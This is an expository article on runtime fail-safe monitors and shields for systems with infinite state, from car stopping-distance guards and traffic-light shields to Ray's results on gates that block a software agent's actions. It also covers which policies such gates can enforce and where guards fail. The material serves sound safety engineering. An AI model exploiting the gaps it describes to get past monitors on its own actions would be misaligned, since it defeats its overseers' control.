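# Runtime fail-safe monitors for systems with unbounded or infinite state

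## What a fail-safe monitor does, and what infinite state changes

A runtime fail-safe monitor watches a running system and stops or replaces any action that would break a stated safety requirement. Engineers add one when they cannot verify the system, for example because it is too large to analyse, its supplier withholds the source code, or it consists mostly of a neural network. The monitor enforces only a few critical requirements, so it can be small enough to verify.

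Cars are one current use of fail-safe monitors. In NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned system does the core driving. NVIDIA says a classically programmed stack runs in parallel and adds "redundancy and safety guardrails".

A much simpler car shows the mechanism. Suppose a neural network outputs an acceleration ten times a second. The network is the untrusted controller, meaning that nobody assumes its commands are safe. A small program reads the speed v, in metres per second, and the gap d, in metres, to a stationary obstacle ahead. If the brakes can take 8 m/s off the speed every second, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop, so the program must keep v² ≤ 16d. Before each command takes effect, the program predicts the speed and gap a tenth of a second ahead and checks that they meet this condition. At 20 m/s with a gap of 27.2 m, a command to hold speed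 passes, because the car will be 25.2 m away and will need 25 m to stop. A command to accelerate at 2 m/s² fails, because the car would be 25.19 m away and would need 25.5 m. The program discards that command and brakes.

This reasoning assumes that the brakes can decelerate the car at 8 m/s². On a wet road where they can reach only 5 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 m, and the car can hit the obstacle even though every test passed.

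### States, runs and bad prefixes

A state assigns a value to every variable of the system; for the simple car, it is the pair (v, d). A transition is one step from a state to the next, and a run is the sequence of states that successive transitions produce. A requirement specifies which conceivable runs are acceptable.

Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives the standard definition. Let L be the set of acceptable infinite runs. A finite run x is a bad prefix if no infinite continuation y puts x·y in L. The requirement is a safety property if every infinite run outside L has a bad prefix. The paper's example is the rule that every message received was previously sent. A finite run in which a message arrives without having been sent is a bad prefix, because nothing that happens afterwards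 can make the run acceptable.

Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers a seller who must serve every customer who has paid. However long a customer has waited, the seller could still serve them at the next step, so no finite run proves a violation and there is never a point at which a monitor should act. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If the seller must serve each paying customer within a hundred steps, a run in which one has waited a hundred steps without being served is a bad prefix.

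The definition ranges over all continuations, including physically impossible ones. A car doing 20 m/s five metres from a wall has not yet produced a bad prefix, because the definition allows its next state to be a standstill. A monitor that waited for the bad prefix would react only at the moment of impact. To act earlier, it needs some knowledge of how the system moves. In *A Framework for the Design and Validation of Efficient Fail-Safe Fault-Tolerant Programs*, Jhumka, Suri and Hiller extend the safety specification to also rule out "potentially bad events", which can lead to a violation later. The stopping-distance condition is an extension of this sort. It confines the car to its recoverable set, the states from which braking can still keep it safe.

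### The parts of a monitor

A monitor observes the system, evaluates a safety predicate on the observation and the proposed action, and either allows the action or blocks it and uses a fallback. In the car, the monitor reads the two sensors, checks the inequality, and either passes the command or discards it and applies the brakes.

Jhumka and colleagues give a small software example. A program computes z := y + x and sends z to an actuator, and the safety requirement is that z stays between 10 and 50. Suppose a fault has corrupted the memory, so that x = 15 and y = 60. Neither value breaks the requirement by itself, since the requirement concerns only z, but the next assignment would make z equal to 75. The remedy is a detector, a condition attached to one action, which may run only in states where the condition holds. Here the condition is 10 ≤ x + y ≤ 50, and the program checks it just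 before the assignment. If it fails, the program can halt. (A detector can go wrong by letting a dangerous action through or by stopping a harmless one.)

Observation is the easiest part to take for granted. One of Schneider's policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and he notes that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. If the monitor's definition of sending omits one, the program can violate the policy even if the predicate is correct. Schneider also requires isolation, meaning that the program must not be able to write to the monitor's variables.

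A fail-safe fallback preserves safety but may not preserve full service. In *Detectors and Correctors*, Arora and Kulkarni distinguish fail-safe tolerance, under which a program keeps only the safety part of its specification when faults occur, from masking tolerance, under which it keeps the whole specification. Jhumka and colleagues name nuclear power plants and train control as places where fail-safe tolerance is appropriate. For example, stopping a train on open track delays it but can prevent a collision. A monitor that never let any train move would be just as safe, so specifications also include a liveness part to rule out programs that do nothing.

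Some systems, however, cannot halt, such as an aircraft in mid-air. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) covers hardware such as a traffic light controller, which has to output something at every step, so the monitor may neither stop nor delay it. Instead, the monitor, called a shield, immediately replaces a wrong output with a permitted one.

Fault tolerance, computer security and control engineering each have their own version of the fail-safe monitor. Arora and Kulkarni argued that a fault-tolerant program consists of an ordinary program plus added components, and showed that any program satisfying a safety specification contains detectors. Schneider (2000) studied execution monitors, a class that includes firewalls and the access checks in operating systems. They follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a security policy. Control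 engineers use Simplex, an architecture that pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should fly the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller derived from the older 747. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second".

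### Why a table works for a traffic light

The light that Bloem and colleagues guard stands where a highway crosses a farm road. Both roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not pass from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. The first two rules depend only on the present, but the third needs memory, and three states of memory are enough. The complete safety specification fits in a small table:

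| Lights at the last step | Permitted now, no emergency vehicle | Permitted now, emergency vehicle approaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway green | Highway green, or both red | Both red |
| Farm road green | Farm road green, or both red | Both red |
| Both red | Anything except both green | Both red |

With three memory states, two values of the emergency signal and four combinations of lights, there are 24 cases, of which 10 are allowed. An engineer can read them all in a few minutes. The controller behind the light may use traffic sensors, pedestrian buttons and weather data, but these inputs add no cases to the table.

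An infinite-state system has no such table, and there are three different reasons why a system can be infinite.

The first source of infinite state is real-valued variables. There are infinitely many speeds between 20 and 21 m/s. A digital computer rounds them, but two 64-bit numbers still have 2¹²⁸ combinations, so a table of them would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rows. A coarser grid needs fewer rows but is less accurate. For example, one cell might cover speeds from 19 to 21 m/s and gaps from 24 to 28 m. The car can stop with room to spare at 19 m/s with a 28 m gap, but it cannot stop in time at 21 m/s with a 24 m gap. A single entry for the whole cell would therefore make the monitor either brake unnecessarily or permit a crash. Smaller cells reduce this error but require more rows. Halving the cell width doubles the number of rows for each variable, so with ten variables the table becomes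 1,024 times larger.

Some policies require state that can grow without bound. Schneider describes an access-control policy whose state consists of a set of users and programs, a set of objects such as files, and a set of triples recording who has which right to what. Some operations create new users and objects. The state is finite at any given moment, so the monitor can store it exactly, but it has no maximum size. A table written at design time therefore has no row for an account created later. A counter with no upper limit causes the same problem.

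A monitor can also run into difficulty when the amount of history it must store keeps growing. A long run alone does not cause this. The traffic light may run for decades, but its monitor still needs to store only the last step. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must at every step equal the sum of all its earlier values, where the running sum can outgrow any storage fixed in advance. He did not think this mattered much in practice, since the security policies of real systems needed only modest storage and he saw no reason to expect others to differ. That seems right for his read-then-send policy, which needs a single bit, but less convincing for the rule about messages. To check that each message received was previously sent, a monitor has to keep a record of everything sent, unless the messages carry something like sequence numbers that let it discard old records.

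The concepts behind fail-safe monitors still apply to systems with infinite state, but many of the methods for constructing the monitors do not. Arora and Kulkarni require only that each variable have a non-empty set of possible values, so their concept of a detector applies to a continuous speed as well as to an on/off switch. Jhumka and colleagues, who generate detectors automatically, require every variable to have a finite set of values, and their method needs more computation as the number of states grows. Bloem and colleagues compute their shield by solving a game on a finite graph.

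### Solvers and undecidable questions

A formula replaces the table. Evaluating v² ≤ 16d takes the same few operations for any speed v and gap d, so the infinite state space adds almost no work at runtime. It does make the monitor harder to design, because the formula has to be right in infinitely many states, and nobody can check them one at a time.

A solver is a program that takes a formula with unknown numbers in it and determines whether any values make the formula true. It returns those values if they exist and otherwise reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. To prove a claim about all states, the designer uses the solver to search for a counterexample. The claim is proved if the solver reports that none exists.

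For the car, the claim might be that full braking always preserves the stopping condition. After a tenth of a second of full braking the speed is v − 0.8 and the gap is d − 0.1v + 0.04. (This is for speeds of at least 0.8 m/s; below that the car stops within the step, which is a separate and easy case.) A counterexample would have to satisfy both

v² ≤ 16d and (v − 0.8)² > 16(d − 0.1v + 0.04).

Multiplying out the second inequality gives v² − 1.6v + 0.64 > 16d − 1.6v + 0.64, which simplifies to v² > 16d. This contradicts the first inequality, so no counterexample exists for any speed or gap. Now suppose the brakes take a tenth of a second to engage. The car covers 0.1v metres in that time without slowing, so the second inequality becomes v² > 16(d − 0.1v). A solver can now return the counterexample v = 20 and d = 25. The first inequality holds, but a step later the car is 23 m from the obstacle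 and still needs 25 m to stop. The designer can see from this case that the formula needs a larger margin.

Some limits on solvers apply to all computation. A class of questions is undecidable when no algorithm can answer every question in it correctly in finite time. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever halt, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Whether a finite-state system can reach an unsafe state is always decidable, because an algorithm can check every reachable state. The same question is undecidable for programs with two unbounded counters and instructions to add one, subtract one and test for zero. Decidability also depends on the kind of formula a solver is given. Algorithms can determine whether any system of linear inequalities has a solution, and can do the same for polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, although the polynomial case can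 take impractically long. No algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations over the whole numbers.

Many programs with counters are easy to prove safe, even though safety is undecidable for the class as a whole. Undecidability rules out a tool that succeeds on every program in the class, so any tool will sometimes run forever, give up, or settle for an approximate answer. This is a nuisance at design time but a hazard in a monitor that has to check the next command within a tenth of a second. The fail-safe response is to treat a missing answer as a refusal and switch to the fallback. Schneider's monitors avoid the problem by definition, because every predicate they evaluate must be computable and give an answer on every input.

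## Writing the safety predicate

Somebody has to turn a safety requirement from a sentence into a formula before a solver or a monitor can use it. The sentence usually leaves out details that the formula needs. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a drone that lands on a ship. In words, the drone must first move to a position 20 m behind the ship. The formula also needs a height, which Schirmer sets at 20 m above the ship, and a tolerance, which Schirmer sets at 2 m, because no drone can hover at an exact point.

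### Conditions on states and actions

The simplest predicate is a condition on the current state. If a drone may not fly above 200 m, the monitor compares the altimeter reading with 200 m, but by the time the reading is 201 m, the drone has already broken the limit.

To prevent violations, the predicate has to cover the state and the proposed action together. If the drone is at 198 m and the controller commands a 5 m climb over the next second, the drone will reach 203 m and exceed the 200 m limit, even though its current altitude is safe and a 5 m climb is safe from most altitudes. The designer can derive the guard for the climb command by replacing h in the state condition h ≤ 200 with the predicted next altitude h + c, where c is the commanded climb. This gives h + c ≤ 200. The car's monitor applies the same substitution to v² ≤ 16d.

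### Conditions on the history

Some requirements depend on how the system reached its present state. In *Automating the Addition of Fail-Safe Fault-Tolerance*, Gärtner and Jhumka use a program with a single variable x, which may equal 4 only if it equalled 2 earlier. A step from 3 to 4 is therefore acceptable in the run 2, 3, 4 but a violation in the run 0, 3, 4, so the current value of x is not enough to determine whether the step is allowed.

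This requirement is not fusion closed. A specification is fusion closed if, whenever two acceptable runs α·s·β and γ·s·δ pass through the same state s, swapping the parts after s gives two more acceptable runs, α·s·δ and γ·s·β. The runs 0, 3, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 4 are both acceptable, but joining the start of the first to the end of the second at x = 3 gives 0, 3, 4, which is not. The requirement "x is never 1" is fusion closed, because a swap cannot introduce a value that neither run contained. If a safety specification is fusion closed, the current state is enough to judge the next step, so the designer can write the whole requirement as a set of forbidden steps from one state to another.

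Adding a history variable repairs a specification that is not fusion closed, because the variable records whatever the monitor will need to know later. Let h hold all earlier values of x. The requirement becomes "never x = 4 while h does not contain 2", which is a condition on the enlarged state (x, h). Arora and Kulkarni's theory of detectors assumes fusion closure, but they argued that this is not restrictive because adding history variables can always make a specification fusion closed.

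Storing h takes memory. Gärtner and Jhumka count the states for a program in which x normally runs from 0 up to 4 and a fault can make it jump from 1 to 3. If h may be any sequence of values, there are infinitely many states. If faults cannot corrupt h, then h takes only five values, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 states where the program had 5. A single bit recording whether x has been 2 would also work, with 10 states. Gärtner and Jhumka use only 6, adding one state that in effect splits x = 3 in two. Runs that came through 2 and runs that jumped to 3 then end up in different states, and only the former can go on to 4.

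A system with real-valued variables has infinitely many states, so it makes more sense to measure the monitor's memory than to count states. Recording whether something has ever happened takes one bit, and recording how many readings in a row it has happened for takes one number. An average over the last minute also takes little memory, because the monitor can summarise parts of the minute and combine the summaries. A median needs every reading, and Schirmer would keep such functions out of monitors that run in flight.

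### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for requirements about the order of events. Its basic statements are true or false at each step, for example "the drone is at waypoint A". A formula combines them with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators:

- *always p*: p holds now and at every later step.
- *next p*: p holds one step from now.
- *p until q*: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
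- *previous p*: p held one step ago.

"Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step. Schirmer translates "fly to waypoint G, reaching first A and then B" as

((not atB) until atA) and ((not atG) until atB) and (eventually atG).

The first part keeps the drone away from B until it has reached A. But "until" also requires the drone to reach A eventually, and the last part requires it to reach G. These are liveness requirements, so only the order is left for a fail-safe monitor. The order is easier to write in terms of past states. Let the one-bit history variable seenA be true if atA is true now or seenA was true at the previous step, and define seenB the same way from atB. The rule is then "always: if atB then seenA, and if atG then seenB".

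Plain LTL has no numbers. Schirmer's example is a requirement that the average altitude may change by at most 5 m from one second to the next. In LTL this becomes "always altitude_varies_at_most_five_meters", and separate code has to compute the averages, subtract them and compare the difference with 5. A reviewer who reads the formula doesn't see this arithmetic, and a solver cannot check it.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), who build shields for robots, use LTL modulo theories, an extension of LTL in which the basic statements can be formulas over numbers. If m is the average altitude, the requirement becomes "always |m − previous m| ≤ 5". The extension is undecidable in general, so tools support only fragments that a solver can handle.

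Schirmer mostly uses the language RTLola, which does something similar with streams. A stream is a sequence of values that the monitor updates as readings arrive, and it can refer to its own past values. For example, a count of consecutive altitude violations is 0 if the altitude is at most 200 m, and otherwise its previous value plus one.

Many engineers write monitors by hand. Schirmer compares a handwritten monitor with an RTLola version for the rule that after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within a second. The RTLola version takes three lines. The handwritten version, in pseudocode, takes about forty and needs a separate thread for the timer. Schirmer uses it to show that such code is hard to read, but it also contains a mistake he does not mention. It overwrites its record of success at every reading, so a drone that climbs promptly and then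 levels off before the second is up triggers a false alarm.

### A margin instead of a yes or no

Signal temporal logic (STL) puts time limits on the operators, as in "always, from now until five steps from now". It also gives each formula a number, called its robustness, that measures how far the run is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. Each basic statement has the form f ≥ 0, where f is a function of the state, and its robustness is the value of f. "Not" flips the sign, "and" and "always" take the minimum, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. In Schirmer's version, a run satisfies the formula exactly when the formula's robustness is at least zero.

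In the ship landing, f is 2 minus the drone's distance in metres from the target point. The drone must eventually reach the position and stay there for five steps, which means six consecutive readings with f ≥ 0. Suppose seven readings put it at these distances:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance (m) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
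| f | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The smallest f is −0.6 in readings 1 to 6 and 0.3 in readings 2 to 7. "Eventually" takes the larger of the two, so the robustness is 0.3 and the drone meets the requirement with 0.3 m to spare.

The monitor can use this number to account for sensor error. If each measured distance can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, each f can be wrong by the same amount, and taking minima and maxima cannot increase the error. The true robustness then lies between −0.2 and 0.8, so the monitor cannot conclude that the drone held its position. It could if the error were at most 0.3 m.

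The size of the number means less when a formula mixes quantities with different units. If a drone is 3 m below its altitude limit and 0.5 m/s below its speed limit, "and" gives 0.5. With speed in kilometres per hour, the same flight gives 1.8. The sign is still right, but a designer who wants to compare margins has to rescale them first, for example as fractions of each limit.

### A guard that lets the system through

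A formula can also be precise and still wrong. Kim and colleagues give an example they call highly simplified, in which an action a moves the position from x to x + a, and the position must never go below zero. Their rule is that if x is below 1, then a is not below −1. This rule allows a = −1 at x = 0, which moves the position to −1.

At x = 0.5, the action a = −0.8 passes because −0.8 is not below −1, and the next position is −0.3. The rule also places no condition on a when x is 1 or more, so a = −3 passes at x = 2 unless the actuator has its own limit.

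This mistake is easy to miss in testing. Whenever the rule blocks an action, x is below 1 and a is below −1, so x + a is below zero and the block is justified. The errors are all among the commands that passed, so an engineer who reviews only the blocked commands won't find them.

The problem is that the rule uses separate thresholds for x and a, but safety depends on their sum. Stricter thresholds can make the rule safe, but they can also block harmless actions. If a always lies between −1 and 1, the rule "if x is below 1, then a is at least 0" keeps the position from going below zero, but it also blocks a = −0.5 at x = 0.9, which would have led to a safe position of 0.4. Substituting x + a for x in the requirement x ≥ 0 gives the exact guard, x + a ≥ 0, which allows an action if and only if the next position is acceptable.

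### Units, sensor error and wind

The guard x + a ≥ 0 is exact only if x is the true position and only a changes it. In practice the monitor has a measurement m of the position. If the measurement can be off by up to 0.1, the true position may be as low as m − 0.1, so the guard has to be m + a ≥ 0.1. If wind can also push the vehicle by up to 0.2 per step, the guard becomes m + a ≥ 0.3. If the wind has no known limit, or the vehicle cannot push back hard enough, no guard can ensure safety and the specification is unrealizable. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tries to make this defect understandable.

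A fixed allowance does not cover sudden glitches, such as a satellite position that jumps and then returns. One remedy is to count consecutive violations and raise the alarm only when the count exceeds ten. But with ten readings a second, the alarm then comes one second after the first bad reading, and a drone climbing at 5 m/s gains another 5 m in that time. If 200 m is a hard limit, the designer has to set the threshold lower to make up for the delay. For a related reason, one of Schirmer's specifications warns early, raising the alarm at 200 m or when the average over two seconds exceeds 180 m.

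Units are another source of error. Schirmer's listings give them only in comments, which the compiler ignores. His formula for the point behind the ship uses cos(180 + h) and sin(180 + h), where h is the ship's heading in degrees, but the trigonometric functions in most programming languages take radians. With a heading of zero, code that passed degrees to these functions would put the target 12 m behind the ship and 16 m to one side. That is still 20 m away, so a test that checked only the distance would not reveal the error.

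Schirmer also found a case where the formula did what its designers intended, but they had underestimated the wind. A geofence is a virtual boundary for an aircraft. His monitor terminates the flight at the fence, and the aircraft must land within a buffer zone beyond it. He simulated this at wind speeds from 0 to 12.4 m/s. Two fixed-wing aircraft with parachutes always landed inside the buffer. A gyrocopter, which spirals down, sometimes overshot it in strong wind, especially when it flew straight at the fence with a tailwind. Schirmer suggests either enlarging the buffer, so that the flight ends earlier, or forbidding flights in such wind. Forbidding them makes the wind limit a written assumption that someone can check before take-off.

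### Reviewing a specification by counterexample

A reviewer can look for such errors by using a solver to search for a state and an action that the guard permits but that lead to a violation. For the one-dimensional rule, the conditions are x ≥ 0, the rule itself, and x + a < 0. One solution is x = 0.5 and a = −0.8. If the reviewer replaces the rule with x + a ≥ 0, the conditions contradict each other, so no counterexample exists. If the reviewer then adds the measurement error and the wind as unknowns, counterexamples reappear and persist until the guard includes the full margin of 0.3.

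Schirmer's tool SpecVerifier does this for specifications with memory. The writer adds assumptions about the inputs and assertions about the outputs, and the solver Z3 searches for a run that satisfies the assumptions and breaks an assertion. To cover runs of any length, the tool uses induction. It checks the opening steps, where earlier values do not exist yet, and then checks that if the assertions held at earlier steps, they hold at the next one. (Streams can also refer to later values, so it checks the end of the run separately.)

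He applied the tool to ten avionics specifications based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The people who wrote the specifications had tested them on log files and in simulation and believed them correct. The tool found errors in four of them. One was supposed to warn when fuel fell below 50, 25 and 10 percent, but it calculated the fuel used instead of the fuel remaining. All three warnings would have been on at take-off and off with the tank nearly empty. The assertion that exposed the error was that once the fuel is below a level, it stays below it. If the tank starts at 100 litres, the faulty formula puts the level at 5 percent when 95 litres remain and at 15 percent when 85 remain, so the 10 percent warning switches off.

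Another specification was meant to detect a frozen acceleration sensor by checking whether recent readings were all equal. At the start of a flight there are no earlier readings, so the monitor used a default of 0.0. If the first real reading were also 0.0, the monitor would have reported the sensor as frozen. Schirmer considers this unlikely, but such a false alarm could activate an emergency procedure.

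The method finds only errors that contradict an assertion. If someone had typed 1 percent instead of 10 for the last fuel warning, all the assertions about fuel would still hold. The method can also reject a correct specification, because the induction may start from a state that the system never reaches. In one of Schirmer's examples, a sum is always zero, but the solver may start from a sum of 95, add 10, and report that the sum exceeds its limit of 100.

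Such proofs also depend on their assumptions. One specification activates a parachute when an aircraft above 100 m leaves the geofence, and orders a climb when a landing attempt goes badly. It must never do both at once, and the proof that it doesn't assumes the aircraft is never outside the geofence while landing. An aircraft blown across the boundary on its approach could get both commands.

Schirmer therefore has the monitor check the assumptions during operation as well, and evaluate the assertions only after an assumption has failed. Compared with checking everything at every step, this cut the processing time per event by up to 64 percent when all assumptions held. When they all failed, processing took up to 34 percent longer, so a designer has to allow for the slower case.

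## Checking that a monitor can enforce the predicate

A designer can state a requirement correctly even though no monitor can enforce it. One example is "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". A solver would find no contradiction in its temporal logic formula, "always: if pay then eventually confirm". But enforcement also depends on what a monitor can observe, compute and remember, and a designer can check these limits before building anything.

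### Why stopping actions enforces only safety properties

Schneider's execution monitors can only let a run continue or end it, and he derived three limits from this.

A monitor observes only the current run, not the others the program might have produced, so it cannot enforce exact policies on information flow. Suppose a program reads a salary and then prints 7. This leaks information if the program prints 7 only for salaries above a certain level, but not if it prints 7 for every salary, and the monitor can observe the same run in either case.

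A monitor also cannot rely on later steps to make a run acceptable. If every payment must be confirmed, a program that stops after paying but before confirming breaks the rule, so the monitor would have to block the payment even if the program was about to confirm it. Finally, every violation must become certain after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never act on it. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

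Ending more runs than necessary never breaks a safety property, so a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original one. Designers can use this to replace a policy that no monitor can enforce. The rule against sending messages after reading a file keeps the file's contents out of messages, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. Two such monitors in series enforce both of their policies, so a designer can check a long list of requirements one at a time. (This does not carry over to shields, because one shield's replacement action may break another shield's rule.)

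### The monitor has to compute the answer

Some safety properties have no monitor. According to Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, Viswanathan added the condition that a program must be able to detect every violation in finite time. The program may run forever if there is no violation.

A monitor that must block violations, rather than only detect them, needs an algorithm that decides for every finite run whether it violates the rule. Take the rule that a factory may never install a control program that will one day halt. This is a safety property, because the violation is certain from the moment of installation. A monitor could run a copy of each installed program and raise an alarm when the copy halts. It would detect every violation eventually, but only after the installation. To block the installation, it would have to determine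 in advance whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs. The factory can make blocking possible by adopting a stricter rule, such as installing only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they never halt.

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider show that the class of policies described by Schneider and Viswanathan is only an upper bound, because it includes some policies that no execution monitor can enforce. They also distinguish two reasons a monitor may fail. It may be unable to observe a relevant event, which a better algorithm cannot fix, or it may observe everything but lack the computational power to prevent the violation.

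### Holding actions back

Besides ending a run, an edit automaton can hold an action back, let the program continue, and carry out the action later. For the payment rule, it withholds each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases the payment followed by the confirmation. If the confirmation never comes, it never releases the payment. Either way, the actions that take effect satisfy the rule, and if a program always confirms its payments, all of them take effect.

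Edit automata enforce infinite renewal properties, which Falcone and colleagues define as those for which every acceptable infinite run has infinitely many acceptable finite prefixes. At the end of each such prefix, the automaton can release everything it holds. For the payment rule, this is whenever no payment is waiting for a confirmation. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, but enforcing many of these properties requires an edit automaton with infinitely many control states.

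Holding back an action works only if the program can continue without its effect. If the payee sends the confirmation on receiving the money, it will never come while the monitor withholds the payment. Some actions also cannot wait, such as a brake command, which is useless half a minute late. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray 2026), a preprint on software agents that send e-mails and move money, considers gates that must allow or block each action before it takes effect and cannot postpone it. If such a gate blocks the first payment, it interferes with a program that was about to confirm. If it allows the payment, the program may go on sending e-mails forever without confirming, and the gate cannot get the money back. No such gate can therefore enforce the payment rule without also disrupting programs that obey it.

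Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property but does not always make it enforceable. If the confirmation has to follow within ten minutes, the rule is violated once ten minutes pass without it, and the gate cannot prevent time from passing. The results Falcone and colleagues survey assume that the monitor can observe and control every event. If the rule instead allows at most ten other actions before the confirmation, a gate can enforce it by blocking the eleventh.

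### The exact condition for gates over unbounded data

The actions in Ray's model carry data such as recipients and amounts, which can take infinitely many values. The gate has a finite set of control states, a fixed number of registers that each hold one data value, and counters. It may also use yes-or-no answers from outside sources, such as whether a text contains personal data. The theorem assumes these answers are correct, so it does not account for the error rates of learned judges.

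A gate is sound if every run it lets through satisfies the policy. It is transparent if it doesn't change runs that already satisfy the policy. Ray's theorem applies to policies that at least one run satisfies. For such a policy, a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's kind of memory is enough to recognise the policy's good prefixes. A good prefix is a finite run that can still be continued into one that satisfies the policy.

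One direction of the proof constructs a gate, assuming that the memory can recognise good prefixes. The gate runs the recogniser alongside the program and blocks any action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. It is sound because every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, and the gate never lets one through. It is transparent because every finite prefix of an acceptable run is good, so the gate blocks none of its actions.

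For the converse, suppose a gate is sound and transparent but the policy is not a safety property. Then some run x, such as a payment followed by e-mails forever, violates the policy without containing a bad prefix. The gate receives the actions of x one at a time. Every prefix of x also begins some acceptable run. A transparent gate must allow that prefix in the acceptable run, and it receives the same actions in both cases, so it allows the prefix in x too. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness.

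The policy must therefore be a safety property, and the gate itself is the recogniser. Given any finite run, the gate allows every action if the run is a good prefix, because it is transparent, and blocks at least one if the run contains a bad prefix, because it is sound.

The preprint's definition of soundness does not quite support this proof. Under that definition, a gate is sound if it never lets a bad prefix through. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, so even a gate that allowed everything would be sound. The proof works if soundness also requires every infinite run that passes the gate to satisfy the policy.

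Ray shows that a gate that can substitute one action for another cannot enforce more policies than one that can only block actions, although substitution may disrupt the program less. If the gate may use any algorithm and any amount of memory, the memory condition becomes the one from the factory example, which requires an algorithm that can decide whether any given finite run is a good prefix.

### Detecting violations and preventing them

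Much of the literature is about whether a property is monitorable, which is different from whether a monitor can enforce it. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, by Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, uses a definition from Pnueli and Zaks in which a monitor only reports. A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle for good whether the run satisfies it. "The drone eventually reaches G" is monitorable because reaching G settles it, but a monitor can never report or prevent a violation. The payment rule is not monitorable, because another payment can always reopen the question, yet an edit automaton can enforce it.

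A monitor can also meet the definition and be useless. Diekert and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires printable text in a 7-bit code with 33 non-printable characters. A monitor could check for only one of those 33 characters.

Definitions of monitorability differ. *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) considers the requirement "either p is always true or q is eventually true". Under the usual definition, a monitor reports "don't know" until q occurs, even if p has already failed. The paper proposes judging the run as if it ended now, which distinguishes runs where p has failed from runs where it has held so far. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) arranges several definitions in a hierarchy and verifies its proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A fail-safe monitor must be able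 to block every violation in time, and a claim that a tool handles monitorable properties does not show that it can.

### Cheap steps and undecidable questions

A predicate can be easy to evaluate at the next step even if nobody can predict whether a run will ever violate it. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program may never write to the boot sector, which occupies positions 0 to 511 of the disk. A monitor only needs to compare each write address with 511. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever write there, because a program might do so only after some other computation halts.

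The same gap can appear in the analysis of the monitor's own specification. A basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything, since a rule that never does is probably a mistake. Ray shows that this question is undecidable for specifications with two counters that can go up and down. The proof encodes a two-counter machine, a program whose numbered instructions are of three kinds:

- add one to a counter and go to a given instruction;
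- if a counter is zero, go to one instruction, and otherwise subtract one and go to another;
- halt.

The specification has two actions, *tick* and *safe*. The monitor stores a two-counter machine's current instruction number and its two counters, which start at zero. At each *tick* it carries out one instruction, and the rule forbids the *tick* that would reach "halt". After *safe*, the rule allows everything forever, which guarantees that acceptable runs exist. If the program issues only *ticks*, the monitor's memory after n *ticks* matches the machine's after n steps, so the rule can block an action if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every such rule, whether it can ever block an action would therefore solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, which is undecidable.

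At each *tick*, the monitor only looks up an instruction, may compare a counter with zero, and adds or subtracts one. But two-counter machines can carry out any computation, although very slowly. One of them can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. To determine whether the corresponding rule ever blocks a *tick*, an engineer would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that no such number exists.

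The analysis becomes possible again if counters can only grow and the specification compares them only with fixed numbers. Suppose a rule forbids access to an account after more than three failed logins. Counts of 4, 5 and 4 million all have the same effect, so the analysis can treat them as one value, "more than 3". It then has to consider only five values (0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3"), and the result is still exact because the count never decreases. If a successful login subtracted one, 4 and 5 would no longer be equivalent, since 4 would drop to 3 but 5 would stay above it.

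Ray proves that for this restricted class the question is in PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can answer it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the specification. The time may still grow exponentially. For example, ten counters with limits of 1,000 have about 10³⁰ combinations of values. A search may have to check many of them, but it needs to store only a small number at once.

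The result also requires that, if each account has its own counters, as with a spending cap per recipient, one account's counters do not affect another's. The specification also must not compare two counters. A balance that goes up and down can be tracked with two counters that only grow, total deposits and total withdrawals, and it is zero when they are equal. A specification that could compare them could therefore encode the two-counter machine again. Many common policies meet these restrictions, including requiring authentication before access and banning messages after the user has revoked permission.

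### What more memory buys

*On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Rosu, 2012) shows that there are as many safety properties as real numbers. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so most safety properties have no monitor that a computer could run. The paper also shows that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily complex, so we can infer little about how much time or memory a monitor needs from the fact that its requirement is a safety property.

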